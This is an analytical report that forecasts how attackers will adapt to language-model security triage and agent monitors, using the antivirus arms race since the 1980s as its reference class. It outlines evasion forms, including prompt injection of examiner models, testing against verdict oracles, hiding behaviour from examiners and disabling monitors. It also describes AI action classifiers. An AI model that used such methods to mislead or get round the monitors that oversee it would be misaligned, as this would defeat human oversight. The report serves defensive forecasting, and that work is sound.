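# Forecasting Attacks on AI Security Monitoring from the Antivirus Record

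## Background: malware detectors, AI triage and the forecasting question

Malware is software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer. Companies have sold programs that detect it since the late 1980s, and malware authors have been changing their code to evade those programs ever since. Since 2023, security teams have also been able to use large language models, which take a suspicious file or alert as input and produce a written judgement of it. AI triage means using such a model to decide whether a file, software package or alert is harmless or needs human attention. Attackers have begun to respond. The forecasting question is how fast that response will grow and what forms it will take, and the closest thing to a track record for answering it is the long contest between malware authors and antivirus companies.

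### What a detector does, and how it errs

A malware detector takes an item, usually a file or a record of what a program did, and returns a verdict. The oldest method compares the file with signatures, fixed patterns such as byte sequences that analysts have found in known malware. Rutgers University's *Defenses Against Malware*, a set of course notes, describes methods that vendors added later. Heuristic scanners assign points for suspicious traits and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Sandboxes run the program on an isolated machine and record which files it changes and which servers it contacts. Anomaly detectors learn what normal activity looks like and report departures from it. Most current products combine several of these methods. Many organisations also run endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that monitors what programs do on a machine as well as what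 their files look like.

All of these methods can flag a harmless item, which is a false positive, or miss a real attack. A detector's recall is the share of real attacks it finds. Changing the detection threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and some cases are hard to classify at any threshold. For example, Rutgers University points out that both legitimate software firms and malware authors use packers, which are tools that compress or scramble a program's code.

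Because malware is rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. For example, if a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scans a million files, of which 100 are malicious, it catches 99 of the malicious files but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 100 alarms is real. In general, if b is the share of items that are malicious, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). In this example, perfect recall would add only one true alarm. For half the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

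This is why a second examiner that looks only at the alarms is appealing. If it also had 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it would pass on 98 real attacks and 100 false alarms, which a person could read in a few days. This calculation assumes that the two examiners err independently, but an attacker who builds a file to get past both is trying to make them fail together.

### How a security operations centre handles alerts

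In a large organisation, alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches the organisation's systems. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes how tier-1 analysts usually look at each alert and either close it or escalate it to tiers 2 and 3 for deeper investigation. Many alerts are benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched correctly but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. An analyst has to check local context to recognise them. A colleague whose time is wasted on a wrongly escalated alert notices the mistake, but a wrongly closed alert may never get another look.

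Estimates of the workload vary widely. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts it at thousands of alerts per team per day in many centres, with one to five minutes for each. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (SANS Institute, 2026), which a vendor sponsored, gives the example of a mid-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 750 hours, the work of nearly 94 analysts over eight hours without a break. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security staff, reports a much lower median of roughly 100 alerts a day, though a few very large organisations pull the mean close to 1,000. The average organisation still left about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored later proved to matter. Kohgadai's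 employer, Prophet Security, sells AI triage, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, but it is still plausible that alerts would often go unexamined if a model didn't assess them.

### Where language models now sit

Language models do four jobs in this system, and the first is analysing single files. VirusTotal is a Google service that runs submitted files through many antivirus engines and shows the results. On 24 April 2023 it announced Code Insight, which uses a language model to summarise what a file's code does (VirusTotal, 2023). Code Insight at first covered a subset of PowerShell files, which are scripts for administering Windows. The model received only the file's content, without the engines' results. VirusTotal's examples included a password stealer that no engine had caught and a harmless installer that nine engines had flagged. SC Media reported that Code Insight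 had analysed more than 650,000 malware samples by spring 2024.

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a more ambitious system, which analyzes a program with reverse-engineering tools and decides on its own whether it is malicious. Axios' *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware* (2025) reports that, in a test on nearly 4,000 files, almost nine in ten of the files the system flagged as malicious were malware, but it found only about a quarter of all the malware in the test.

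The second job is alert triage. Microsoft's Security Copilot began as an assistant that answered analysts' questions. Microsoft has since added agents that act on alerts themselves, and the longest established of these handles emails that employees report as phishing. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent resolves alerts it judges to be false positives and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it finds a real threat. Microsoft says that more than 90% of reported emails are harmless in most organisations, so the agent mostly closes alerts. Its extension to cloud and identity alerts is still in preview. Google Cloud announced a comparable agent in 2025. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) report in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* that it has investigated over 5 million alerts, which is the company's own figure.

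The third job, scanning software packages, has the longest history. Programmers build on free components from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), and attackers plant malicious ones there. Lysenko (2023), writing for the security company Socket, described how its staff had used GPT-3 since October 2022 to summarise the hundreds of npm packages that its other tools flagged each day. Tuning the model involved the same trade-off between the two errors. At a low temperature, a setting that governs how varied a model's output is, the model tended to call nothing malicious. At a high temperature, it flagged packages too readily and its output became incoherent. The team settled on 0.6. When Socket opened the tool to the public, it told customers to treat the warnings as advice, and the warnings did not block anything by default.

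ClawHub, a newer marketplace, gives the model more authority. It is the public store of add-ons, called skills, for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. The OpenClaw project sends each new skill to VirusTotal, and a "benign" verdict from Code Insight approves it automatically. Skills flagged as suspicious get a warning label, and those flagged as malicious cannot be downloaded. The project cautions that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe.

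The last job is monitoring AI agents. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user before every command or change to a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative, in which a separate language model acts as a classifier and reviews each action before it runs. According to documentation quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocks actions that go beyond the task or that hostile content seems to have prompted. At OpenAI, a model instead reviews the company's internal coding agents after a session has ended and passes suspicious cases to people, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

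Several of the launch dates come from secondary sources. Plushcap's *March 2023 Summaries* (2023), an index of company blogs, places Socket's public launch in March 2023, and Vumetric's *Microsoft Introduces GPT-4 AI-Powered Security Copilot Tool to Empower Defenders* (2023) dates the Security Copilot preview. The sources for later steps are Burckhardt's *Enhanced Security Scanning with Improved AI Alert Defaults* (2024) for Socket; Microsoft (2024) and Microsoft's *Agents built into your workflow* (2025) for Security Copilot; The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) for ClawHub; and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) for Claude Code.

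| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Socket starts using GPT-3 internally on npm packages | Lysenko |
| March 2023 | Socket AI opens to the public | Plushcap |
| 28 March 2023 | Security Copilot enters preview | Vumetric |
| 24 April 2023 | VirusTotal launches Code Insight | VirusTotal |
| 25 March 2024 | Socket announces AI malware alerts on by default | Burckhardt |
| 1 April 2024 | Security Copilot goes on general sale | Microsoft |
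| 5 August 2025 | Microsoft unveils Project Ire | Axios |
| 18 November 2025 | Microsoft starts adding Security Copilot to its E5 business subscription at no extra charge | Microsoft |
| February 2026 | ClawHub starts approving skills on a Code Insight verdict | The Hacker News |
| 24 March 2026 | Anthropic launches auto mode | Willison |
| By 9 June 2026 | Google's alert triage agent is generally available | Ramsey and Chakravarty |
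| 7 August 2026 | Anthropic announces auto mode as the default on most Claude Code plans | Anthropic |

In 2023 a model wrote a paragraph that an analyst read alongside other evidence, so an attacker who corrupted it gained little. By 2026 the same kind of output could close an alert, admit an add-on to a store or let a command run. A forecast that counts from April 2023 therefore starts when attackers could first see the defence, which may be two or three years before they had much to gain by deceiving it.

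The number of organisations that have reached that point is uncertain. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), with 444 responses, found that 79% of centres use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Those figures include older machine learning as well as language models. Kohgadai found that 40% of respondents run AI in their centre and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. Among the users, who number only about 100, 57% have a person review every verdict before closing the alert, and none give the software full autonomy. So a large minority of these centres probably close some alerts based only on a model's verdict.

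### Who responds, and how to time it

Attackers differ in what they want from an evasion. Mass criminals depend on volume, so they adopt whatever is cheap and easy to copy and drop it when it stops making money. State-backed groups choose their targets, can spend months on one, and have good reason to keep a working method secret. Experimenters, including researchers, hobbyists and pranksters, want to show that something can be done and often publish it. It can be hard to tell from outside which group an attacker belongs to. VirusTotal's *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026) describes a ClawHub user who had published 314 skills as of early 2026, all malicious and built on a similar pattern, which looks like mass crime. The same store also held skills that spread or persisted in worrying ways but resembled art projects or demonstrations.

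These differences matter for measuring an adaptation lag, the time from a defence's deployment to a stated stage of the attackers' response. Four stages cover the range:

1. First known attempt: the earliest public evidence that someone tried to defeat the defence.
2. Reuse by others: an unconnected attacker takes up the same method.
3. Use in real operations: the method turns up in attacks on actual victims.
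4. Routine use: the method is an ordinary feature of attackers' tools, and defenders expect to meet it.

An experimenter can reach the first stage within days, even if no criminal follows. The stages can also occur out of order, since a state-backed group may start at the third and stay unnoticed for years. Defenders mostly learn of the attempts that failed, so each stage may have begun earlier than its recorded date. It can also be unclear whom an attempt was meant to deceive. Socket's launch post already mentioned a package with reassuring comments that the company took to be aimed at the AI, though the package's author may have written them for human reviewers.

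The response itself can take five forms:

- Changing appearance: altering what the malware looks like while it does the same thing, as polymorphic malware does with every copy.
- Withholding behaviour from the examiner: acting harmlessly whenever the surroundings look like a sandbox or a test.
- Testing before release: trying drafts against a test oracle, meaning any detector or service whose verdict the attacker can see, until one passes.
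- Misleading or disabling the examiner: switching off the security software, or using prompt injection, text in the examined material that the model may treat as an instruction instead of evidence.
- Moving to a channel nobody examines: delivering the attack through a kind of file, account or add-on that the defence does not cover.

### Forecasting from a reference class

A reference-class forecast takes the spread of outcomes in similar past cases as its starting estimate, then adjusts for whatever is peculiar about the new case. To predict how long a kitchen renovation will take, for example, a forecaster would start with how long the last thirty kitchens took instead of adding up the steps in the builder's plan. Past outcomes already include the delays and surprises that plans leave out. However, the forecaster has to choose which cases count as similar, and a different set can give a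 different estimate.

For AI triage, the past cases would be earlier defences against malware. Each has a deployment date and may have dates for some of the four stages. The two settings are similar in structure, and closely so: an automated system judges material that the attacker wrote, the attacker can often find out the verdict, and attackers who get through make money. The antivirus record also contains many rounds, in which defenders deploy something, attackers adapt and defenders respond. People in the industry drew the parallel immediately. Lysenko predicted "an arms race" over code comments written to avoid AI detection, and VirusTotal's post launching Code Insight said it expected attackers to develop new ways to evade the tool.

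There are also reasons to distrust the match. The cases are not independent, because the same companies, and often the same criminals, appear in many of them. The record also over-represents defences that attackers bothered to beat, which makes the typical lag look shorter than it was. Building an engine that rewrites a virus with every copy took skill, whereas anyone can type a sentence addressed to a language model, and Lysenko found GPT-3 "quite easy to trick" in both directions. This is a reason to expect a first attempt sooner than the older cases would suggest. However, patchy adoption and human review leave attackers less to gain, which is a reason to expect that such attacks will take longer to become routine.

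The antivirus record fits the monitoring of AI agents least well. There, the monitor examines an action that another model proposes, and the trouble may come from that model's own error or from hostile text it has read. Where no malware author is testing drafts and selling the result, the antivirus lags are much less useful for forecasting the timing of attacks.

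## Case histories: rounds of detection and evasion since the 1980s

The antivirus record divides into roughly eight rounds, from the signature scanners of the late 1980s to the tools that ransomware gangs now use to switch off EDR. Most accounts of these rounds come from companies that sold antivirus software, so the dates they give are generally more reliable than their claims of success.

### Signatures and encrypted viruses

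The first viruses that infected program files spread exact copies of themselves. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*, explains that a researcher could use as a signature any sequence of instructions that appeared in every copy of a virus and in no other program. Reading whole files was slow on the computers of the time, so many scanners checked only the beginning and end of a program, where most viruses attached themselves. This worked until 1992, when a virus called Commander Bomber began appearing in less predictable places within programs, according to Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo*, part of a history supplied by the British antivirus company Dr Solomon Software.

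*The evolution of self-defense technologies in malware*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, names Cascade, a virus of the late 1980s, as the first that tried to defend itself against antivirus programs. Cascade encrypted most of its code with a key that changed from copy to copy, so the main body no longer contained a fixed sequence that could serve as a signature. But a short routine had to decrypt the code before it could run, and that routine was identical in every copy, so vendors took their signatures from it instead.

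Scanning for decryption routines made false positives more likely, because many of these short routines offered only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, which a harmless program might contain by chance. Vendors therefore added a second check. When a scanner found a suspicious routine, it tried to undo the encryption and examine the decrypted code, which often worked because most virus authors used simple schemes. By 1997 Nachenberg considered encrypted viruses easy to detect.

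Cascade nevertheless kept circulating for years. The trade journal Virus Bulletin published monthly counts of incidents reported to it in the UK, and Cascade accounted for 5 of the 85 in its April and July 1992 tables. Presumably many of the affected machines had no scanner, or an old one.

### Polymorphic viruses and the kits that spread them

About two years after Cascade, virus authors began changing the decryption routine as well, creating polymorphic malware, which looks different in every copy. Mark Washburn wrote the first example, known as 1260, in 1990. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses*, a press report from May 1992, instead names Flip, a virus from July 1990, as the first.

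Computer Knowledge's *1990 The Game Gets More Complex* reports that the longest sequence common to all copies of Washburn's early viruses was two bytes. In random data, a given two-byte sequence turns up about once every 65,536 positions, so a scanner that searched for it would flag many uninfected programs. Researchers had to write a small program for each virus to test whether the bytes in a file could be one of the possible decryption routines. Some vendors couldn't do this because they had been copying their signatures from a newsletter, IBM's scanner or competitors, and two years later many products still missed these viruses.

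Few users noticed, because Washburn's viruses hardly spread. Tequila was the first polymorphic virus to reach large numbers of people. Its Swiss author had not meant to release it, but a friend stole a copy and planted it on a shareware vendor's master disks. Computer Knowledge's *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism* dates the outbreak to April 1991. A few scanners could detect Tequila by May, and Virus Bulletin (1991) published an analysis in its June issue, but not all the major scanners detected it reliably until September.

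Reliable detection mattered because viruses replicate. Suppose a scanner finds 99% of infected files and the user cleans them all. The remaining 1% start a new outbreak, and the copies most likely to survive the next scan are again the ones the scanner cannot detect. After enough rounds, a disk could be full of infections while the scanner reported none. A 1% miss rate could therefore be a serious problem with a virus, even though it would be tolerable for a malicious file that does not copy itself.

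In January 1992 a Bulgarian virus writer who called himself Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that could make other people's viruses polymorphic. Its users had to know how to program but not how the engine worked. Many scanners failed to detect the first viruses built with it, and researchers expected many more. Only a dozen or two appeared, because virus writers had realised that a scanner able to recognise the engine's output in one virus could recognise it fairly easily in all of them.

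Getting from partial to complete detection still took work. *Hunting For Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie) recalls independent tests in which most scanners missed some of the engine's output, occasionally as much as 10%. But *The Engine that Kills! A Mutating Menance!* (Bishop, 1992) reports that McAfee Associates announced in May 1992 that its customers had nothing to fear from the new viruses. A month later Ross Greenberg, who wrote a rival scanner, complained in Virus Bulletin (1992) that an unnamed competitor was advertising full detection while missing a whole disk of samples. The best evidence of complete detection came in September, when Virus Bulletin (1992) reported that its technical editor had run his own scanner overnight against slightly more than a million samples without a miss. If those samples were typical, the true miss rate was very probably below about 3 in a million.

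Virus-making kits for people who could not program arrived that summer. Two of them, VCL and PS-MPC, generated complete viruses from a menu or a settings file, and people used them to make dozens of viruses within a year. The kits let many more people produce viruses, but the viruses were mediocre. Virus Bulletin found that the heuristic scanners of the day already caught everything VCL and PS-MPC had produced, as did programs that simply checked whether files had changed.

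Computer Knowledge's *1993 Polymorphics and Engines* describes a later engine, from a Dutch group, that was much harder than Dark Avenger's to detect without false alarms. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) reports 50 engines by mid-1996, 13 of them in circulation, and says virus authors commonly shared them. Only about 5% of the more than 8,000 known viruses were polymorphic, and just 20 of those polymorphic viruses were spreading among users.

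Virus writers responded faster to heuristic, or rule-based, scanners. In June 1992 Virus Bulletin described a virus called Creeper whose author had apparently rewritten a routine to avoid looking suspicious to these scanners, even though few people used them yet. The same issue described a virus named Gotcha-E, which contained fragments of several other viruses to mislead anyone examining it. The fragments caused some scanners to name the wrong virus, and a cleaning tool that acted on the wrong name could ruin the file. Virus Bulletin doubted that the trick would catch on, since some scanner was likely to detect a virus full of known signatures.

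### Generic decryption

By 1992 the main problem with hand-written detectors was the labour they required. According to Computer Knowledge, a researcher who needs a day to take apart each virus can handle about 250 a year, and one who needs an hour can handle 2,000. The number of known viruses had risen from 200–300 to about 1,000 during 1991, and polymorphic viruses took longer than most to analyse. In early 1993 XTree became the first major company to quit the antivirus market.

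The solution was generic decryption, which means running a suspect file in a simulated computer until its hidden content shows itself, then scanning that content. Eugene Kaspersky says that he built the first antivirus emulator, the simulated computer this requires, in 1992 (Kaspersky (2019), in *Emulator technology*, is the only source for the claim). Wider adoption came later. Writing in January 1997, Nachenberg said that several companies had added generic decryption to their scanners over the previous two years. The process works like this:

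1. The scanner loads the suspect program into a simulated computer, where it can do no damage to the real one.
2. The program starts running from its normal starting point. In an infected file, this leads to the virus's decryption routine.
3. The routine decrypts the body of the virus, exactly as it would on a real machine. The scanner keeps track of which parts of the simulated memory have changed.
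4. At intervals, the scanner searches those parts for ordinary signatures.
5. If it finds one, it reports the virus by name. If the program seems harmless, or time runs out, the scanner moves on to the next file.

This worked because every copy of a polymorphic virus contained the same body under its encryption, and the virus had to decrypt that body before the computer could execute it. A mutation engine might produce billions of different decryption routines, but the scanner no longer had to recognise any of them. It let the routine run and then examined the decrypted body. False positives also fell, because the signature now came from the long, unchanging body rather than from a few bytes of a routine that might resemble legitimate code.

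Nachenberg says that virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate engine, while the method cut the time researchers needed to respond to a new polymorphic virus from days or months to minutes or hours. He was not a neutral judge, since he had developed Symantec's version of the technology. Ször and Ferrie, who also worked for Symantec, later gave a similar estimate of a few minutes to a few days. There seems to be no independent measurement of the speed-up, but a speed-up of some size is believable, because adding a signature to an existing scanner is clearly less work than writing and testing a new detection program.

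The limit is that the scanner must decide when to stop. Most files are clean, so there is no hidden virus to find however long they run. Nachenberg estimates that running every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses. On a disk with 5,000 programs, that would take more than 17 days. Stopping after the first 15 instructions would be fast but would miss viruses whose decryption routines began with instructions that did nothing. There is no general rule that gets this right every time, and Nachenberg compares the problem to Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will ever finish. (Later work on the theory of viruses contains related proofs that perfect detection is impossible.)

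Vendors had to rely on rules of thumb to decide when to stop simulating a program. *EMULATORS for Generic Decryptors*, a technical article on the method, suggests running a program until it writes something to the screen, because viruses usually didn't do so before decrypting themselves. Symantec describes a scheme that gave every file an initial 10% probability of infection. Odd behaviour raised the figure, ordinary behaviour lowered it, and the simulation ended when it reached zero. Such rules needed constant retuning. In Symantec's illustration, a set of rules that detected 500 viruses might lose 10 when someone adjusted it to catch 5 new ones. Symantec's own product instead compared each running program with profiles of specific known viruses and stopped once none matched. This was faster, but it worked only if researchers had already seen the virus or its engine.

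Attackers knew about these limits early. Symantec acknowledged in 1996 that a small number of viruses already resisted generic decryption. From December 1998 onward, virus writers produced Windows viruses that rewrote their entire body in each copy, leaving no constant body for the scanner to find. Ször and Ferrie, who call these viruses metamorphic, expected them to be the next big challenge, but they turned out to be rare. Konstantinou reports in *Metamorphic Virus* (2008) that no real example had circulated since 2002 and attributes the scarcity to how hard they were to write.

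The round ended mostly because attackers changed what they were writing. The move from DOS to Windows forced virus authors to relearn basic techniques. Others turned to email worms or to viruses in documents, the latter of which put an end to some of the scanners that had survived the polymorphic years. Later, most malware took the form of Trojans, stand-alone programs that don't copy themselves. Securelist argues that an engine for disguising each new copy was rarely worth building for a program that made no copies. Generic decryption therefore lasted about as long as the problem it was designed for, but the simulated computer stayed in use for longer. Kaspersky was still using one in 2019, when the most advanced attackers were still adding checks to their malware to recognise it and the company was still adjusting it in response.

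### Mass-produced variants and reputation

In the 2000s attackers found an easier way to make every copy different. They ran finished programs through packers, so that a tiny change to the original produced a file with an entirely new sequence of bytes, and they automated the process on their own servers. Norton's *The New Model of Consumer Protection* calls this "server side polymorphism", in which each visitor to an attacker's website receives a slightly different file. Older polymorphic viruses carried their engine with them, so researchers who captured the virus could study the engine too, but when the engine stays on the attacker's server, researchers see only the files it produces.

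The volume overwhelmed analysts. Symantec published about five new signatures a day around 1999, according to ITWeb. In 2008 it created more than 1.6 million, or about 4,400 a day. That was 60% of all the signatures the company had ever made, according to Enterprise Strategies' *Web Increasingly Dangerous as Threats Grow at Record Pace, Symantec Report Reveals* (2009). Steve Trilling, who ran Symantec's research team, told Fortune in *To catch a cyberthief* (2009) that "you just can't keep scaling at that rate."

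*Reputation-based Security*, by Seshadri, Ramzan and Nachenberg, reports both 120 million distinct threats in twelve months and 20,000 to 40,000 new threats discovered per day. The daily figure adds up to at most 15 million a year, so the two numbers must count different things. The paper's data on how few people each variant reached are more informative. The average variant in the Vundo malware family reached 18 Symantec users, and the average Harakit variant reached 1.6. If a vendor writes a signature after the first victim reports a file, it can protect at most 17 other people from the average Vundo variant, and often nobody from a Harakit variant.

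Vendors responded by judging files partly by their history. A reputation system collects anonymous reports from millions of computers about which programs they run, and treats rare programs as suspect. When attackers make a new file for each victim, none of those files has a good reputation. If they instead send the same file to many people, ordinary signatures become useful again. The drawback is that new or specialised legitimate software also has few users. Symantec's first version advised people against running rare programs but let them decide.

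*Using the wisdom of crowds to address the malware long tail* says that Symantec had begun working on reputation-based security three years earlier, in about 2006. The company released its first reputation-based product in September 2009, according to Nachenberg and Seshadri's *An analysis of real-world effectiveness of reputation-based security*. ABC News' *New protection system to anticipate PC invaders* reports that McAfee, Panda Security and Trend Micro had introduced comparable predictive systems since February of that year. So four large vendors adopted similar approaches within about eight months, but only after attackers had been mass-producing variants for several years. Reputation remains in use, and Google's Safe Browsing measurements are better evidence of how well it works than the vendors' launch material.

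### Machine-learning products and the Cylance case

In the 2010s several companies sold products that used machine learning to recognise malware no analyst had seen. The best known was Cylance, an American company founded in 2012. Cylance trained its model on large collections of harmful and harmless files, then used it to score new files before they ran. The score depended on broad statistical patterns, so small changes that would defeat a signature often did not change it.

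In July 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, announced a generic alteration that made Cylance's antivirus product accept most of the several hundred malware samples they tried. Cylance objected that this was not a universal bypass, since other parts of its product could still stop an attack, but it released a fix within days. The product had been on sale since about 2014, so the first well-known general evasion came roughly five years after its release.

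That figure is an upper limit on how long the weakness went undiscovered, because a criminal who found it earlier would have had good reason to keep it secret. But there seems to be no public evidence that anyone used it against real victims, so the case may never have got past the first stage. It is also unclear how well the fix worked, because although it addressed the weakness Skylight Cyber had reported, the product still depended on a learned model, and an outsider with a copy could keep looking for other weaknesses.

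Many attackers had relied on the Mutation Engine, so one good detector could catch all the viruses that used it. Cylance's customers, by contrast, all relied on much the same model, so anyone who found a way to evade it could affect every customer until the company changed the model. Large language models used for triage may have this problem too, at least where many security teams use the same model in a similar way.

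### EDR and attempts to switch it off

Vendors also turned to watching what programs do. Around 2007 Securelist predicted that malware would be "ultimately powerless in the face of behavioral analysis," because a program's appearance is much easier to change than the actions it must take to do what its author wants. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, the mature form of this idea, record events such as one program starting another or changing many files at once, and send them to a central system for analysis. The Gartner analyst Anton Chuvakin named the category in 2013, and the products spread through large organisations over the following decade.

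Securelist's prediction overlooked how much attackers could gain by switching the monitor off, although the article listed this as a very common tactic against existing security software. The tactic was already old. Symantec had described Natas, one of the 20 most prevalent viruses of 1996, as designed to attack antivirus software as well as evade it. EDR is exposed to the same tactic because part of it runs on the computer the attacker is trying to control, and an intruder with enough privileges there may be able to interfere with it.

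Tools built to disable security products are now called EDR killers. In February 2020 the security company Sophos described attacks in which the RobbinHood ransomware gang shut down security products by abusing a flaw in a legitimate driver, software that runs with very high privileges. In May 2023 a seller on a criminal forum was advertising a tool called Terminator that supposedly disabled a long list of products. By 2024 the ransomware operation RansomHub was supplying its partners with an EDR killer. By 2025, when Sophos linked versions of one such tool to eight ransomware groups, the practice was routine, at least among organised ransomware gangs.

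Microsoft's main countermeasure is a list of vulnerable drivers that Windows blocks. Microsoft turned the list on by default in Windows 11 in 2022. It helps with drivers Microsoft knows about, but attackers can look for others, much as they once changed a virus to get past a published signature. This round is still going on. The effort gangs put into tools for disabling EDR suggests that EDR hinders them, since they would have little reason to pay for such tools if EDR missed them anyway.

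### How long each round took

Each adaptation lag in the table is counted from the deployment of the defence. Dates marked "c." are approximate, and so are lags calculated from them. The other dates are accurate to the month or year shown.

| Defence | First known attempt | Spread to victims or other attackers | Defenders' answer | Did the answer last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed signatures, c. 1987 | Cascade, c. 1988 (c. 1 year) | Cascade itself spread widely | Signatures for decryption routines, c. 1989 | Until 1990 |
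| Signatures for decryption routines, c. 1989 | 1260, 1990 (c. 1 year) | Tequila, April 1991 (c. 2 years) | Hand-written detectors, in all major scanners by September 1991 | For individual viruses, but it took too much labour |
| Hand-written detectors, c. 1990 | Mutation Engine, January 1992 (c. 2 years) | Several viruses by September 1992; shared engines common by 1996 (c. 6 years) | Detectors for the engine within months; generic decryption, c. 1995 | Yes, while polymorphic viruses mattered |
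| Heuristic scanners, c. 1991 | Creeper, by June 1992 (c. 1 year) | Not known | Retuned rules | Only with constant upkeep |
| Generic decryption, c. 1995 | Resistant viruses, by 1996 (c. 1 year) | Metamorphic viruses from December 1998 (c. 4 years), never routine | Regular changes to emulators | Yes, still in use in 2019 |
| Signatures written at scale, c. 1999 | No clear first case | Mass-produced variants routine by 2008 (c. 9 years or less) | Reputation systems, February to September 2009 | Yes, alongside other methods |
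| Machine-learning products, c. 2014 | Cylance bypass, July 2019 (c. 5 years) | No known criminal use | Fix within days, July 2019 | Unclear |
| EDR, c. 2013 | RobbinHood, February 2020 (c. 7 years or less) | Terminator on sale, May 2023 (c. 10 years); routine among ransomware gangs by c. 2025 (c. 12 years) | Driver blocklist on by default, 2022 | No |

In the early rounds, someone usually tried to evade a new defence within a year or two. Price and access probably explain part of the longer lags for machine learning and EDR. A virus writer in 1992 could easily get a scanner and test drafts against it, whereas the newer products were expensive and mostly sold to companies. Criminal testing services later made such tests easier. Slow adoption also matters, because few attackers will bother to defeat a product that few of their victims use. Measuring from when a defence became common would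 therefore shorten the last two lags considerably.

Defenders took between a few days and about five months to patch an existing detection method, but replacing one took years. About five years passed between the first polymorphic virus and the spread of generic decryption, and Symantec spent about three years building its reputation system. The replacements lasted longer than most of the patches because they made the attackers' easiest way of varying their malware useless or even counterproductive.

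### What case histories cannot show

The biggest problem is selection, because historians of malware remember the viruses that were clever or frightening, which were not necessarily the ones that did much damage. Greenberg estimated in June 1992 that only about 50 of the 1,500 known viruses had been found in circulation. The Mutation Engine dominated that year's coverage, yet none of the viruses known to use it appears among the 85 British incidents in Virus Bulletin's April and July tables. Polymorphic viruses in general were still a real problem, since three that The Christian Science Monitor lists as polymorphic (Flip, Tequila and Spanish Telecom) account for 16 of the 85 incidents. Even these counts are imperfect, because people could report only the infections that they or their scanners had noticed.

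Nobody counted the failed attempts. Ten famous evasions might have come from twenty attempts or from two thousand, and the success rate would differ by a factor of a hundred. The table also leaves out defences that attackers never beat or never attacked, which makes the typical lag look too short, and evasions that stayed secret, which makes it look too long. There is no obvious way to tell which error is larger.

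The sources are also less independent than they look, because much of the evidence that generic decryption and Symantec's reputation system succeeded comes from one engineer, Nachenberg, and his employer. Nachenberg wrote both of the 1990s accounts of generic decryption, developed the product that one of them promotes, and co-wrote two of the papers on the reputation system. His technical explanations do hold up well, and other companies adopted similar methods.

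## Long-run measurements of working detectors

Case histories record evasions that somebody noticed, but they rarely show how common those evasions were. A few research teams have examined large collections of web pages, emails or programs spanning several years. Because these studies also count attacks that used no evasion, they give a better idea of how fast and how far an evasion method spreads.

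### Google's frozen detector

The most informative study is *Trends in Circumventing Web-Malware Detection* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2011), which analysed records of about 1.6 billion pages from Google's Safe Browsing service, covering December 2006 to April 2011. Safe Browsing warns people before they open a dangerous web page. In 2011 it had more than 400 million users and, according to Google, showed about 3 million malware warnings a day. It mainly targeted drive-by downloads, in which a page exploits a flaw in the visitor's browser to install malware without permission.

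The service examined each page in four ways:

- A virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software, opened the page in an unpatched browser and recorded any new processes or changed files.
- A browser emulator, a simplified imitation of a browser, processed the content that the virtual machine had downloaded and identified the flaw under attack.
- Several antivirus engines scanned the same content.
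- A reputation system checked whether the page loaded anything from domains that had distributed malware before.

A classifier then combined the four results into a verdict.

Because Google kept improving this system, its original records don't clearly show how attacks changed over time. If the service found 1,000 sites using some trick one year and 3,000 the next, attackers might have tripled their use of it, or Google might have become better at spotting it. To separate the two, the researchers rescored stored copies of about 160 million pages from 8 million sites with one version of the detector, from the end of October 2010. Differences between pages from 2007 and pages from 2010 should then come from the pages, not the detector. The sample contained every page up to 12 October 2010 that at least one of the four methods had found suspicious. It also contained a random 1% of the other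 pages, so that the 2010 version could find malware that earlier versions had missed.

Freezing the detector leaves two problems. A stored copy contains only what the server sent at the time, so if the server sent Google a harmless page, no later detector can find malware in that copy. The 2010 detector also reflected years of hindsight about attacks from 2007 but almost none about attacks from September 2010, so it probably caught a larger share of the old ones. The rescored data are therefore better evidence of what attackers did than of how well the service protected people.

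### How fast web attackers moved

Attackers replaced their domains fastest. Between 2007 and 2009, the median domain that distributed malware stayed in Google's data for over a month. That fell to a week in July 2010 and two hours in October 2010. Rajab and colleagues attribute the drop to attackers evading reputation systems and public blocklists, since a new domain has no bad history.

These figures are approximate. A domain's measured life ran from Google's first sighting to its last, so the true lives were longer. But the researchers left out about 295,000 domains that appeared only once and about 330,000 that lasted less than ten minutes, which raised the measured median. The sample also ended on 12 October, so domains that first appeared that month had little time to show a longer life. Even July's figure, which the cutoff affects less, implies that the median life fell by more than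 three-quarters within about a year.

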